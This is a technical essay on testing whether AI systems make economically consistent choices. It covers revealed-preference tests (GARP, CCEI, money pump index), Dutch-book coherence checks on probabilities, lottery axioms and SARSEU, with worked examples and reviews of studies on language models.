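The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that GARP is exactly the condition we need. Write p_t for the prices at purchase t, x_t for the bundle bought, and p_t·x_s for what bundle s would have cost at those prices. For any finite record of purchases, three statements are equivalent:

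1. The record satisfies GARP.
2. There are numbers u_t and positive numbers λ_t such that, for every pair of purchases s and t, u_s ≤ u_t + λ_t(p_t·x_s − p_t·x_t).
3. Some continuous, increasing and concave utility function rationalises the record.

We can read u_t as the utility of bundle t and λ_t as the value of an extra dollar at purchase t. The inequalities limit how good the other bundles can be. A bundle that would have cost $4 more than the chosen one can be better by at most 4λ_t, and a bundle that would have cost $2 less must be worse by at least 2λ_t.

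For the purchases that fail, the inequalities are u₂ ≤ u₁ − 2λ₁ and u₁ ≤ u₂ − 2λ₂. Adding them gives 0 ≤ −2(λ₁ + λ₂), which is impossible because both λs are positive. For the purchases that pass, the inequalities are u₂ ≤ u₁ + 4λ₁ and u₁ ≤ u₂ + 4λ₂. Setting both utilities to 0 and both λs to 1 satisfies them. We can then build a utility function for a packets of coffee and b of tea by taking the lower of the two limits:

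U(a, b) = min(2a + b − 10, a + 2b − 10).

At the first prices, 2a + b is at most 10, so no affordable bundle scores above 0, and (2, 6) scores 0. The same holds for (6, 2) at the second prices, so the program maximised U both times. It also maximised other functions. For example, u₁ = 0 and u₂ = 3 satisfy the inequalities too, so we can't tell from the record whether the program likes the two bundles equally.

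Concavity means, roughly, that extra units of a good do not become more valuable as the buyer gets more of them. Buyers might well violate this, but a budget test cannot detect it. Andrews notes that if any utility function satisfying the "slight improvement" assumption rationalises the record, a concave one does too.

### Running the test

With two goods, any violation shows up in some pair of purchases. With three or more, the evaluator also has to look for longer loops. Suppose the program buys coffee, tea and milk on three occasions and spends $4 each time:

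| Purchase | Prices | Bundle bought | Cost of bundle 1 | Cost of bundle 2 | Cost of bundle 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 2, 3) | (1, 0, 1) | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| 2 | (3, 1, 2) | (1, 1, 0) | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | (2, 3, 1) | (0, 1, 1) | 3 | 5 | 4 |

The three purchases conflict because together they reveal preferences for bundle 1 over 2, 2 over 3, and 3 over 1. No two of them contradict each other. For example, the program bought bundle 1 when bundle 2 was cheaper, but it could not afford bundle 1 when it bought bundle 2.

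A short program can find such loops in a record of any size:

```
for every pair of purchases t and s:
    cost[t][s]   = cost of bundle s at the prices of purchase t
    weak[t][s]   = (cost[t][s] <= cost[t][t])
    strict[t][s] = (cost[t][s] <  cost[t][t])

for every k, then every t, then every s:
    if weak[t][k] and weak[k][s], set weak[t][s] to true

GARP fails if weak[t][s] and strict[s][t] for any t and s
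```

The first block fills in the comparison matrix. The second adds the indirect preferences, using the standard Floyd–Warshall algorithm. In the example, bundle 1 is preferred to bundle 2 and bundle 2 to bundle 3, so the algorithm records a preference for bundle 1 over bundle 3. The last line finds the strict reversal, because the program bought bundle 3 when bundle 1 was $1 cheaper. The second block takes T³ steps for T purchases, which is 15,625 for 25 purchases and about four million for 160.

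The code treats the cost of the chosen bundle as the whole budget. If a system has $10 and spends $7, the test leaves out the other $3. An evaluator should therefore either tell the system to spend everything or record the leftover money as one of the goods.

### Scoring a failure

A single inconsistent choice is enough to violate GARP. Dean (2015) writes in the lecture notes *Testing for Rationality* that real data almost always violate it, so economists need to measure how far a record of choices is from satisfying it. Three measures are common.

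The critical cost efficiency index, or CCEI, measures how far the budgets must shrink before the violations disappear. At efficiency level e, a purchase reveals a preference over another bundle only if that bundle cost at most e times what the buyer spent. The CCEI is the largest e at which GARP holds, or strictly the upper limit of such values. In the coffee and tea example, each rejected bundle cost $8 and the program spent $10, so the conflict lasts until e falls to 0.8. For larger records, the evaluator can find the CCEI by repeatedly halving the range of possible values and running the GARP check each time.

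The money pump index measures how much a trader could gain from the kind of money pump described earlier, as a share of the trader's sales. A trader could buy (4, 2) for $8 at the second prices and sell it to the program for $10 at the first, then buy (2, 4) for $8 at the first prices and sell it for $10 at the second. The trader would gain $4 on sales of $20, so the index is 4/20 = 0.2. If a record contains several loops, Dean adds up the gains from all of them.

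The third measure, named after Houtman and Maks, is the size of the largest set of purchases that satisfies GARP. For the coffee and tea purchases it is one out of two. Unlike the other two measures, it can be computed without prices, so it also works for choices from ordinary menus. However, finding the largest set can take a very long time when the record is large.

The table compares the measures on five records. The two "Dean" buyers have $10 and face prices of (2, 2) and then (3, 1). The loop in the fourth row also comes from Dean's notes, but I set spending at $20 per purchase so that the scores can be calculated.

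| Record | CCEI | Money pump index | Largest consistent subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee and tea: (4, 2), then (2, 4) | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1 of 2 |
| Dean's first buyer: (1, 4), then (3, 1) | 0.80 | 0.25 | 1 of 2 |
| Dean's second buyer: (2, 3), then (3, 1) | 0.90 | 0.15 | 1 of 2 |
| Loop of three $20 purchases with possible savings of $1, $1 and $10 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 2 of 3 |
| $9 budgets: (4, 1) at prices (2, 1), then (3, 3) at prices (1, 2) | 1.00 | 0.17 | 1 of 2 |

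Counting purchases does not distinguish Dean's two buyers, although the first wastes more money. The CCEI can give a high score to a loop that includes a large waste. In the loop of three purchases, shrinking budgets by 5% is enough to break it at one of the steps where the buyer passed up a saving of $1, so the score is 0.95 even though the buyer also passed up a saving of $10. Across a whole record, the worst loop sets the score, which creates the opposite problem. Dean points out that one wild choice can bring the score close to zero, and that adding more violations of the same size or smaller doesn't change it.

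The last record fails GARP but has a perfect CCEI. At the first prices, the buyer chose (4, 1) when (3, 3) cost the same $9, which reveals a preference for (4, 1). At the second prices, the buyer chose (3, 3) even though (4, 1) cost less, at $6, which reveals a strict preference for (3, 3). But shrinking the budgets by any amount makes (3, 3) unaffordable at the first prices, and the loop disappears.

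Andrews proves that an evaluator can avoid this problem by choosing prices at random. The lemma requires the evaluator to draw each set of prices independently from a continuous distribution and not adjust incomes to fit them. The system must spend its whole budget, and each purchase must depend only on its own prices and income. Then, with probability one, the CCEI equals 1 exactly when GARP holds. For any given bundle, the prices at which it costs exactly the budget are such a thin slice of all possible prices that a random draw almost never lands on them. Without such ties, every step of a violating loop is strict, so the loop remains after a small cut in the budgets and the CCEI falls below 1.

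In practice, this means asking each question in a fresh conversation and not rounding prices too much. The money pump index does not need the lemma, because it is positive whenever GARP fails, but a small change in prices can make it jump. If (3, 3) had cost a cent more than $9 at the first prices, the index for the last record would have dropped from 0.17 to 0.

### What a CCEI of 0.8 means

Waste only makes sense relative to a goal, and a buyer who fails GARP has no utility function that fits all of its purchases. This is one difficulty with describing a CCEI of 0.8 as wasting 20% of the budget, as people often do. Andrews reports that the economist Federico Echenique raised substantive concerns in 2021 about common interpretations of the score.

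Polisson and Quah (2024), in *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index*, interpret the score as a measure of cost inefficiency, asking whether the buyer could have reached the same utility for less money. If the coffee and tea program ranks (4, 2) at least as high as (2, 4), it overpaid on the second occasion, when it spent $10 on (2, 4) although (4, 2) cost $8. If it ranks (2, 4) higher, it overpaid on the first occasion. So whatever its utility function, it wasted at least 20% on one of the purchases. Under the utility function min(2a + b, a + 2b), it wasted no more than 20% on either. A CCEI of 0.8 therefore means that, under the utility function most favourable to the program, its least efficient purchase wasted 20% of the money spent.

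This reading gives the number a precise meaning, but it does not cover every way of wasting money. Polisson and Quah give the example of a buyer who buys one unit each of two goods when both cost $1, and two units of each when both cost $2, spending $10 in total. Swapping the two bundles would have cost $8. The choices still satisfy GARP, since the buyer may have wanted more on the second occasion, perhaps for a holiday. A company that wants its purchasing program to stock up when prices are low therefore can't learn from a perfect CCEI whether the program does so.

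The score also depends on which budgets the evaluator picks. Suppose the program always spends 80% of its $10 on whichever drink costs more. At prices (2, 1) and (1, 2), it buys the bundles (4, 2) and (2, 4), which give a CCEI of 0.8. At prices (5, 1) and (1, 5), it buys (1.6, 2) and (2, 1.6). Each of these bundles would cost $11.60 at the other's prices, which is over budget, so the same rule passes with a score of 1. *GARP-EFM* (Aguiar and Kashaev, 2026) cites a 2022 study by Nitsch and colleagues that found the CCEI highly sensitive to how researchers design the measurement. A score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what other buyers would have scored on the same budgets.

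### How much a pass is worth

A system may pass because it is consistent or because the test was too easy. The power of a test is the probability that it detects a system that does not maximise any utility function. To calculate it, we have to assume how such a system would choose. In 1962 the economist Gary Becker suggested considering consumers who choose at random from their budget lines, and in 1987 Stephen Bronars turned this idea into a standard check. The evaluator simulates many buyers who pick uniformly along each budget line, runs the GARP test on each, and reports the share that fail.

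In the coffee and tea example, the random buyer facing prices (2, 1) buys *a* packets of coffee, where *a* is drawn uniformly between 0 and 5, and spends the rest on 10 − 2*a* packets of tea. That bundle is affordable at prices (1, 2) if *a* + 2(10 − 2*a*) ≤ 10, which means *a* ≥ 10/3. So there is a 1/3 chance that the first bundle is affordable on the second occasion and, by symmetry, a 1/3 chance that the second is affordable on the first. A violation needs both, and the two choices are independent, so a buyer with no preferences fails the test with probability 1/9 and passes with probability 8/9.

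More purchases help quickly. If the evaluator offers each budget five times, the random buyer passes only if it avoids the affordable third of the line every time on at least one of the two budgets. The probability of that is 2(2/3)⁵ − (2/3)¹⁰, or about 25%. With ten purchases on each budget, it is about 3%. (A program that always gives the same answer to the same question would need new prices, not repeats.)

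More purchases help only if the budgets overlap because, as Dean notes, every record passes when the choice sets have nothing in common. Adding goods makes longer loops possible, such as the coffee, tea and milk loop, which a test with two goods cannot reveal. In data that Aguiar and Kashaev use, 154 people each made 50 choices among three goods, and only 20 of the people satisfied GARP across all their choices.

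Uniformly random choice is a rather crude model of irrationality, so economists have tried alternatives. Gauthier, Malhotra and Troccoli Moretti (2026) review several in *A Frequentist Approach to Revealed Preference Analysis*. One draws the simulated choices from real buyers' choices. Another measures how much the budgets would have to change before a passing record failed. For the purchases (2, 6) and (6, 2), the budgets would have to grow by 40%, because each bundle cost $14 at the other's prices. A figure this large indicates a weak test.

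Gauthier and colleagues propose a guarantee that doesn't depend on assuming a particular kind of irrational buyer. They assume that small changes in prices and income change what the system buys only by a limited amount. If the evaluator samples enough budgets at random, any rule that fits the record must be close to the system's actual rule, including at prices the evaluator never tried. A system that is far from consistent will therefore fail the test with high probability. They describe this as mainly a theoretical result, because the evaluator has to know how sharply the system's purchases can change. That seems especially hard to know for a language model, whose answers might jump when a price crosses a round number.

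### Results for language models

*The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known budget test of a language model, though it is now mostly of historical interest. In each task, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo divided 100 points between two goods. A run consisted of 25 tasks at randomly generated prices, and there were 100 runs in each of four domains. The goods were two assets with uncertain payoffs in the risk domain, money today and money in a month in the time domain, money for the decision maker and money for a stranger in the social domain, and meat and tomatoes in the food domain.

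Chen and colleagues checked the test's power with Bronars's method and found that 99.9% of simulated random buyers violated GARP. GPT-3.5 mostly satisfied GARP, and its mean CCEI was higher than that of people who did the same tasks. But the model did much worse when the researchers presented the budgets differently.

| Domain | Runs out of 100 that satisfied GARP | Mean CCEI | People's mean CCEI | GPT-3.5 with reversed price wording | GPT-3.5 with 11 listed options |
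|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 95 | 0.998 | 0.980 | 0.901 | 0.843 |
| Time | 89 | 0.997 | 0.985 | 0.884 | 0.908 |
| Social | 81 | 0.997 | 0.967 | 0.698 | 0.871 |
| Food | 92 | 0.999 | 0.963 | 0.894 | 0.780 |

The original wording gave prices as "1 point = X units", and the reversed wording as "Y points = 1 unit". The budgets were the same, so a system that understood both descriptions and had stable preferences would have bought the same things. With the original wording, GPT-3.5 reliably bought relatively less of a good when its relative price rose. With the reversed wording, this pattern nearly vanished in the risk and time domains, and in the social domain GPT-3.5 tended to buy relatively more of a good when its relative price rose. Scores fell for both GPT-3.5 and people, but more for GPT-3.5. Its high scores therefore depended on how the prices were stated.

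The drop with 11 listed options is harder to interpret, because a short list can make a consistent buyer violate GARP. Suppose a program always picks the option with the largest product of coffee and tea, a × b. At prices (2, 1) we offer it only (4, 2) or (0, 10), and at prices (1, 2) only (2, 4) or (10, 0). It picks (4, 2) and (2, 4), the purchases that failed GARP at the start of this section. Yet it never chose between those two, since neither list contained both. When a system picks from a list, the evaluator should infer preferences only over the options on that list. With 11 options spread along each budget line, the distortion should be smaller, but some may remain.

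Chen and colleagues also told the model to answer as a woman or a man, a child or an elderly person, someone with more or less education, or a member of one of two minority groups. Neither these roles nor a higher temperature affected its consistency, although the share of unusable answers rose to 9.8% at a temperature of 1. Professional roles may be different, since Wen's specialist personas reduced compliance with GARP. A company that deploys a model in a professional role, for example as a procurement specialist, should therefore run the test with that role in the prompt.

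*The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models* (Seror, 2025) applies the method to moral questions instead of shopping. Seror tested 39 models in October 2024 on five questions, such as whether it is acceptable to withhold the truth to prevent emotional harm, or to use personal data without consent for a large social benefit. The models rated their agreement from 0 to 5, but in each of 160 rounds they had to pick one of 100 sets of answers, all of which satisfied a budget of 12 points. For example, if the first question has a price of 2 and the others have a price of 1, the answers (3, 2, 2, 1, 1) use all 12 points. A model may not always prefer more agreement, so Seror also varied, for each question, whether a higher number meant more agreement or less.

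The CCEIs were very low, between 0.167 and 0.417. Seror compared each model with 1,000 simulated random choosers that faced the same lists. Seven models scored higher than at least 95% of these choosers. If all 39 models had been choosing at random, we would expect about two to do that well, and the chance of seven or more would be about 0.3%. So at least some of the models were probably not choosing at random. But none of the seven satisfied GARP, and Seror acknowledges that this limits how we can interpret the utility functions he then estimated for them.

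The larger models did not reliably do better either. Llama 3.2 with one billion parameters was among the seven, while 88% of random choosers matched or beat Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters. Some models produced answers stating that they were picking at random.

A score of 0.4 here and GPT-3.5's 0.998 do not show that the models were far less consistent in moral choices than in choices about tomatoes. Seror's lists were random samples of the possible answers, so the set that a model would otherwise have chosen was often missing, and he regards the scores as a likely lower bound. The comparison with random choosers is more informative, because they faced the same restricted lists. All of these models are at least two years old, so the results are a poor guide to how current models would do.

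### Training on consistent purchases

Andrews suggests using the CCEI to train models as well as test them, by penalising a model for the gap between its score and 1. The CCEI suits this better than the money pump index because it changes gradually as purchases change. Aguiar and Kashaev object that the penalty might interfere with training in unexpected ways, that someone has to decide how heavily to weight it, and that the CCEI itself may be unreliable.

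They instead used consistent choices as training data for Chronos-2, an Amazon system that forecasts how series of numbers will continue. They generated 50,000 artificial buyers with 50 purchases each. For every purchase, their program randomly split the budget among three goods and kept the split only if the buyer's history still satisfied GARP. By Afriat's theorem, each such history fits some utility function, so they did not have to choose a formula for the buyers' preferences.

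They then used the model to predict the later choices of the 154 people from each person's first 35 purchases. Training on the artificial buyers cut the error by 31% for the next purchase and by 17–18% over the next 5, 10 or 15. At ten purchases ahead, predictions improved for 121 people and got worse for 33. The training helped even though most of the people violated GARP themselves.

The experiment measures how well the model predicts other buyers' choices, and does not show that the model's own choices would be consistent. It also leaves open how much of the improvement came from GARP, because Aguiar and Kashaev compared the trained model only with the original one and with random guesses. Comparing it with a model trained on artificial buyers who violate GARP would have helped, since that model could also have learned that spending more on one good leaves less for the others.

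### Simple rules that pass

Some very simple rules satisfy GARP at any prices. One is to spend half the money on coffee and half on tea. For a fixed budget, an equal split maximises the product of the two amounts spent. That product is a × b multiplied by both prices, which are fixed, so the rule also maximises a × b. Any other constant shares work too. For example, spending 30% on coffee and 70% on tea maximises a^0.3 × b^0.7, which economists call a Cobb–Douglas utility function. A program also satisfies GARP if it always buys equal numbers of packets, or if it always spends everything on the cheaper drink.

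Testing more budgets would not expose these rules, because the choices they produce are consistent. A test can detect random buyers very well and still fail to distinguish a program that compares bundles from one that splits its budget in half.

Chen and colleagues fitted utility functions with two parameters to GPT-3.5's choices. The first parameter is the weight on the first good (or, for risk, on the better outcome), and the second measures how readily the buyer switches to whichever good is cheaper. The estimated weights were between 0.501 and 0.512 in all four domains, and the switching parameters between 0.466 and 0.520. If both parameters are exactly 0.5, the best way to spend the points is to divide them in proportion to the exchange rates. For example, if one point buys 2 units of meat or 1 unit of tomatoes, two thirds of the points go on meat. A system could do this by copying the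 ratio of the two numbers in the question, without comparing the value of meat and tomatoes. The estimates do not show that GPT-3.5 did this, but such a rule would explain why its estimated preferences were so similar for food, money and risk.

Chen and colleagues suggest that with the reversed wording, GPT-3.5 may have fallen back on the "50-50 split" common in texts about dividing things. But always splitting the points equally would have satisfied GARP, as would always choosing equal quantities of both goods, so this can't fully explain the model's lower scores. A tendency towards even splits would lower the scores only if the model followed it inconsistently, for instance by splitting the points equally at some prices and favouring the more expensive good at others.

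## Testing probabilities and choices under uncertainty

In a budget test, the buyer knows exactly what its money will get, but many decisions have uncertain outcomes. A booking program that recommends cancellation insurance, for example, has to judge how likely the customer is to cancel and how much a cancelled trip would matter to them. An evaluator can ask the system for probabilities and check whether they are consistent with one another, or supply the probabilities and test how the system chooses between lotteries. The most demanding test covers beliefs and values together. The system divides money among bets, and the evaluator checks whether one set of probabilities and one utility function could explain every purchase.

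### Dutch books and de Finetti's theorem

Suppose a system gives rain tomorrow a probability of 0.6 and no rain a probability of 0.5. We can treat each probability as the price at which the system will buy or sell a ticket that pays 1 if the event happens. A trader can then make a Dutch book, a set of bets that guarantees the system a loss, by selling it half of each ticket for 0.30 + 0.25 = 0.55. Exactly one of the two events will happen, so the trader pays out 0.50 and keeps 0.05 whether or not it rains.

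The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved in 1937 that a finite set of stated probabilities is safe from Dutch books if and only if it is coherent, meaning that some probability distribution over the possible states of the world gives every event its stated probability. If such a distribution exists, each ticket's price equals its average payout under that distribution, so the trader's average profit is zero and the trader can't profit in every state.

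We can see the converse by plotting the two probabilities as the point (0.6, 0.5). The tickets pay (1, 0) if it rains and (0, 1) if it stays dry. The coherent answers are the points on the line between those two payoffs. The trader profits by selling both tickets if the point is above the line and buying both if it is below. The same argument works in more dimensions when there are more events.

To measure how badly a system fails, Andrews uses the largest sure loss per unit staked. Write p_i for the stated probability of event i and b_i for the trader's stake, which is negative for a bet against the event. The trader's profit in state ω is

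Π(ω) = Σ b_i (1_i(ω) − p_i),

where 1_i(ω) is 1 if event i happens in that state and 0 otherwise. The evaluator then solves a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly:

maximise v, subject to Π(ω) ≥ v in every state and Σ |b_i| ≤ 1.

In the rain example, the best stakes are −1/2 on each event and the answer is 0.05. Unequal stakes do worse. Staking 0.6 against rain and 0.4 against no rain would lose 0.04 if it rained.

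The program also finds conflicts that simpler checks miss. Suppose the weather in each city is either rainy or dry, and a system gives a probability of 0.8 to each of three statements: Amsterdam and Bangkok will have different weather tomorrow, Bangkok and Cardiff will, and Amsterdam and Cardiff will. Any two of these probabilities are compatible. But at least two of the three cities must have the same weather, so at most two of the statements can be true. A trader who sells the system a third of a ticket on each statement collects 0.80, pays out at most 0.67, and keeps at least 0.13.

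The evaluator has to list every possible state, and the list grows quickly. Twenty logically unrelated events can combine in 2²⁰ ways, or about a million, so it is easier to test many small batches of related events.

### How coherent are language models?

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two sizes of Llama 2, all of them now old. They used 24 pairs of events, half about English weather and half about politics and society. For each pair, they asked separately for the probability of A, B, both, either, and each one without the other. They then combined the answers into sums that should equal zero, such as

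P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B), and

P(A) + P(B but not A) − P(A or B).

The models' sums deviated from zero in the same way as people's do. Sums with equal numbers of plus and minus terms stay close to zero on average, while sums with extra plus terms come out too high. One explanation is that the answers are pulled towards 0.5. For example, a system whose underlying probabilities are 0.3 for A, 0.2 for B but not A, and 0.5 for A or B might report 0.8 times each probability plus 0.1. It would then report 0.34, 0.26 and 0.50, and the first two minus the third would give 0.10 instead of zero. In a sum with equal numbers of plus and minus terms, the added 0.1s cancel, so an evaluator who relied on that sum alone would miss the distortion. Larger models came closer to zero, but none was perfectly coherent.

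Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, used ten such checks on forecasts of real events. They tested eight models from 2024, most of them on 5,000 sets of related questions. Their score is also the profit a trader could guarantee, but against a market maker whose prices follow a logarithmic rule. For an event with stated probability p whose negation has stated probability q, it equals

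−2 log(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)).

| Probability of event | Probability of negation | Largest sure loss per unit staked | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.005 | 0.0001 |
| 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.010 |
| 0.89 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.057 |

The last two rows have the same sure loss, but the logarithmic score is more than five times as high for the last one. The difference between an 11% and a 1% chance of an event not happening can matter a great deal, for instance in pricing insurance. The test also needs some tolerance, because a model's answers vary a little between runs and any variation creates a small Dutch book. Paleka and colleagues therefore counted a failure only when the score reached 0.01, a threshold the rain example just reaches.

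Even by that standard, OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the better reasoning models of its day, failed the negation check on 58% of the sets built from prediction-market questions and 52% of those built from news articles. On its best checks, it still failed 24% of the market sets and 18% of the news sets.

Andrews reports that Chadwick and colleagues, who built money pumps against language models, also turned the models' incoherent probabilities into Dutch books and proposed correcting the outputs afterwards. The philosophical paper *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* argues that incoherence is unavoidable for any system that works by predicting the next word. Even if that is right, an evaluator still needs to measure the size of the Dutch books, because some cost a fraction of a cent and others a great deal. The argument also doesn't rule out a product that corrects a model's probabilities before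 anyone bets on them.

### Coherent probabilities can still be wrong

A system that gives a fair coin a 0.6 chance of heads and a 0.4 chance of tails is coherent but wrong. A forecaster that answers 0.5 to every question passes several of Paleka and colleagues' checks, including the one for negation. We have to compare a forecaster's probabilities with what happened to find out whether it is accurate, or whether it is calibrated, meaning that events it rates at 70% happen about 70% of the time.

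Coherence is still connected to accuracy. Zhu and Griffiths cite a 2010 result by Leitgeb and Pettigrew that for any incoherent set of probabilities, some coherent set is more accurate. In the rain example, if it rains, the answers 0.6 and 0.5 have a total squared error of 0.4² + 0.5² = 0.41, while 0.55 and 0.45 have 0.405. If it stays dry, the totals are 0.61 and 0.605. The coherent answers are better either way, but only by 0.005. If the true chance of rain is 0.1, both pairs are bad forecasts, and the incoherent answers 0.1 and 0.85 would be much better.

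In Paleka and colleagues' data, less consistent models also tended to be less accurate. Inconsistency and forecasting error had a correlation of 0.62 on the market questions and 0.49 on the news questions. Consistency might therefore help in judging forecasts about 2028, whose answers nobody knows yet. However, the models' error rates on MMLU, a general knowledge exam, correlated with the same forecasting errors at 0.55 and 0.38, so much of the link may reflect that more capable models are both more consistent and more accurate. A second measure of inconsistency, based on statistical noise, correlated more strongly with forecasting error, at 0.85 and 0.66. The correlations also differed a lot between individual checks, with 0.92 and 0.71 for conditional probabilities and 0.60 and −0.36 for negation.

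Paleka and colleagues adjusted GPT-4o-mini's forecasts to remove the trader's profit on a given check. The adjusted forecasts did better on that check, but they did not reliably do better on other checks or become more accurate. Training for accuracy, however, may also improve consistency. According to Andrews, models that Chandak and colleagues (2025) trained on the outcomes of forecasts became more consistent, although the training did not target consistency.

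### Choices between lotteries

An evaluator who supplies the probabilities can turn the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms into questions. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) did this in *Sparks of Rationality* as follows, letting the models answer A, B or "Indifferent".

| Axiom | Question | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | $100 today or $105 tomorrow, asked again with the options in the other order | No decision, or a different choice when the order changes |
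| Transitivity | All three pairs from a set of three options, such as telling a lie that saves a life, staying silent while someone dies, and telling a truth that leads to a death | A cycle |
| Continuity | $20 for certain, or $30 with probability p and $10 otherwise, with p rising from 0 to 100% in steps of 5 points | More than one switch between the options |
| Independence | Two options on their own, then each mixed with the same chance of a third | A reversed preference |

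Some of these questions test something slightly different from the axiom. The completeness test mainly detects models that favour whichever option comes first. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) instead measures completeness as the probability that a model's output is one of the options offered. No model is perfectly complete by that definition at a temperature above zero, because every possible word has some chance of appearing.

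The continuity test can't detect violations of continuity, because no finite record of choices can reveal them. A system that switches back and forth as p rises sometimes rejects a better chance of $30 after accepting a worse one. This conflicts with expected utility because it violates the independence axiom.

In their example for independence, Tak and colleagues offer a 67% chance of $30 or a 67% chance of $20, with $10 otherwise in both cases, and tell the model to maximise its monetary gain. The first option is plainly better, so a model can pass by following the instruction. A harder test uses a pair of menus like those of Allais:

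- **Menu 1:** $300 for certain, or an 80% chance of $400.
- **Menu 2:** a 25% chance of $300, or a 20% chance of $400.

The first menu offers a certain $300 or an 80% chance of $400, and the second offers a 25% chance of $300 or a 20% chance of $400. Each option on the second menu is a one-in-four chance of getting the matching option on the first. If a system takes the certain $300 from the first menu, independence requires it to take the 25% chance of $300 from the second. Many people switch to the $400 gamble. The evaluator should leave out any instruction to maximise money, because the $400 gamble has the higher expected value on both menus ($320 against $300, then $80 against $75). A system that followed the instruction would take that gamble both times, whatever it would have chosen otherwise.

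Tak and colleagues also found that compliance fell modestly when they prompted the models to act out an emotion or added an emotional signal to the models' internal activity. In separate tests with no instruction to maximise money, reasoning models tended to choose the option with the higher expected value. Many of the models were small, such as Qwen3-4B and Olmo3-7B, so the results may not hold for the largest current models.

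It is also unclear what hypothetical money means to a model. When one Qwen3 model had to choose between $20 and $30, it wrote in its reasoning that it could not receive money and should answer "Indifferent", but then it chose the $30.

### Testing beliefs and utilities together

A system could have coherent probabilities and a consistent ranking of lotteries but fail to use those probabilities when it acts. Economists test for this with state-contingent claims, which are tickets that pay $1 in one state of the world and nothing in the others. Suppose a system buys claims on rain and on dry weather twice:

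| Purchase | Price of a rain claim | Price of a dry claim | Payout if it rains | Payout if it stays dry | Total spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.60 | $0.40 | $6 | $1 | $4 |
| 2 | $0.50 | $0.50 | $1 | $3 | $2 |

The purchases satisfy GARP, because the first portfolio would have cost $3.50 on the second occasion, when the system had only $2. But they don't fit subjective expected utility with a concave utility function. A buyer with such a function is never risk-seeking, so it arranges to receive more money in one state only if that state is likely enough to justify the price. The first purchase requires a probability of rain of at least 0.6, and the second requires at most 0.5. (We assume that the system learned nothing new about the weather in between.)

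The economists Federico Echenique and Kota Saito found the general condition in 2015 and called it the Strong Axiom of Revealed Subjective Expected Utility, or SARSEU. To apply it, we list pairs of payouts, with the larger payout in each pair on the left. The list is balanced if every state appears as often on the left as on the right, and so does every purchase. For each pair, we divide the price of the left-hand claim by the price of the right-hand one. SARSEU requires the product of these ratios to be at most 1 for every balanced list.

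Here is a balanced list for the two purchases:

| Larger payout | Smaller payout | Price ratio |
|---|---|---|
| $6, purchase 1, rain | $1, purchase 1, dry | 0.60 / 0.40 = 1.5 |
| $3, purchase 2, dry | $1, purchase 2, rain | 0.50 / 0.50 = 1 |

Rain, dry weather and both purchases each appear once on either side. The product is 1.5, so the purchases violate SARSEU.

To see why the lists must be balanced, consider a buyer with a smooth utility function u that buys some of each claim. At its best purchase,

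μ(s) u′(x) = λ p(s),

where μ(s) is its probability for state s, u′(x) is the value of an extra dollar when the payout is x, p(s) is the price of the claim, and λ is the value of an extra dollar in the budget for that purchase. Each price is therefore μ(s) u′(x)/λ. When we multiply the price ratios along a balanced list, every μ and every λ cancels, leaving only ratios of u′. The left-hand payouts are larger, so with a concave utility function their u′ is no higher than on the right, and the product can't exceed 1. We never need to know the buyer's probabilities. Echenique and Saito proved the converse too. If a finite record satisfies SARSEU, some set of positive probabilities and some increasing, concave utility function rationalise it.

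There are infinitely many balanced lists, but a linear program can search them all. It gives each possible comparison a weight of zero or more, with the weights adding up to at most 1, and maximises the weighted sum of the logarithms of the price ratios, subject to the balance conditions. The record violates SARSEU exactly when the maximum is above zero. In the example, the best weights are 1/2 on each comparison in the table, which gives a maximum of (log 1.5)/2, or about 0.20. With 25 purchases and two states, the program weighs at most 2,450 comparisons.

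Andrews converts the pass-or-fail result into a score, E. At level e, a comparison counts only if e times the larger payout still exceeds the smaller one. E is the highest level at which the record passes. In the example, the comparison of $3 with $1 stops counting at e = 1/3, so E is 1/3. If the system had instead bought payouts of $4.20 and $3.70 the first time, and $1.90 and $2.10 the second, it would have spent the same amounts and still violated SARSEU, but E would be 0.90.

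The score can exaggerate small errors by a risk-neutral system, which puts all its money on whichever claim looks like better value. Suppose it bets everything on rain when rain claims cost $0.51 and dry ones $0.49, and everything on dry weather when both cost $0.50. A slight change in its beliefs would explain these choices, but E is 0, because the smaller payouts are zero and shrinking the larger ones never brings them level. Since reasoning models often choose by expected value, this could happen often. The error would be small on an index by Echenique, Imai and Saito (2023), which measures how far the beliefs or prices would have to change to remove the violation. Andrews prefers E for training because the other index changes only when the order of the payouts changes.

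A pass can also be uninformative. A system that always buys equal numbers of every claim satisfies SARSEU at any prices, because each purchase pays the same amount in every state. As of August 2026, Andrews knew of no SARSEU test of a language model.

### Allowing for ambiguity aversion

Subjective expected utility excludes ambiguity aversion, which an evaluator may want to allow. Tak and colleagues offered models a choice between two urns of 50 balls, one with 25 red and 25 black, the other with an unknown mixture. Drawing a red ball from the chosen urn won a prize. Most of the models nearly always chose the urn with the known mixture, far more often than people typically do. The instruction-tuned version of Olmo3-7B chose mostly by the order of the options, which made it look neutral.

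Choosing the known urn once can be consistent with subjective expected utility, because the system may assign a lower probability to drawing red from the unknown urn. The evaluator should therefore also offer the same bet on black. A system that prefers the known urn both times would have to assign red and black each a probability below 0.5 in the unknown urn, which is impossible because every ball is red or black.

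Maxmin expected utility, which Gilboa and Schmeidler introduced in 1989, does allow this pattern. The chooser has a set of probability distributions and judges each option by its lowest expected utility across the set. If its probability of red runs from 0.3 to 0.7, it values either bet on the unknown urn as if the chance of winning were 0.3. It therefore prefers the known urn, where the chance is 0.5. Variational preferences are a broader class that includes maxmin.

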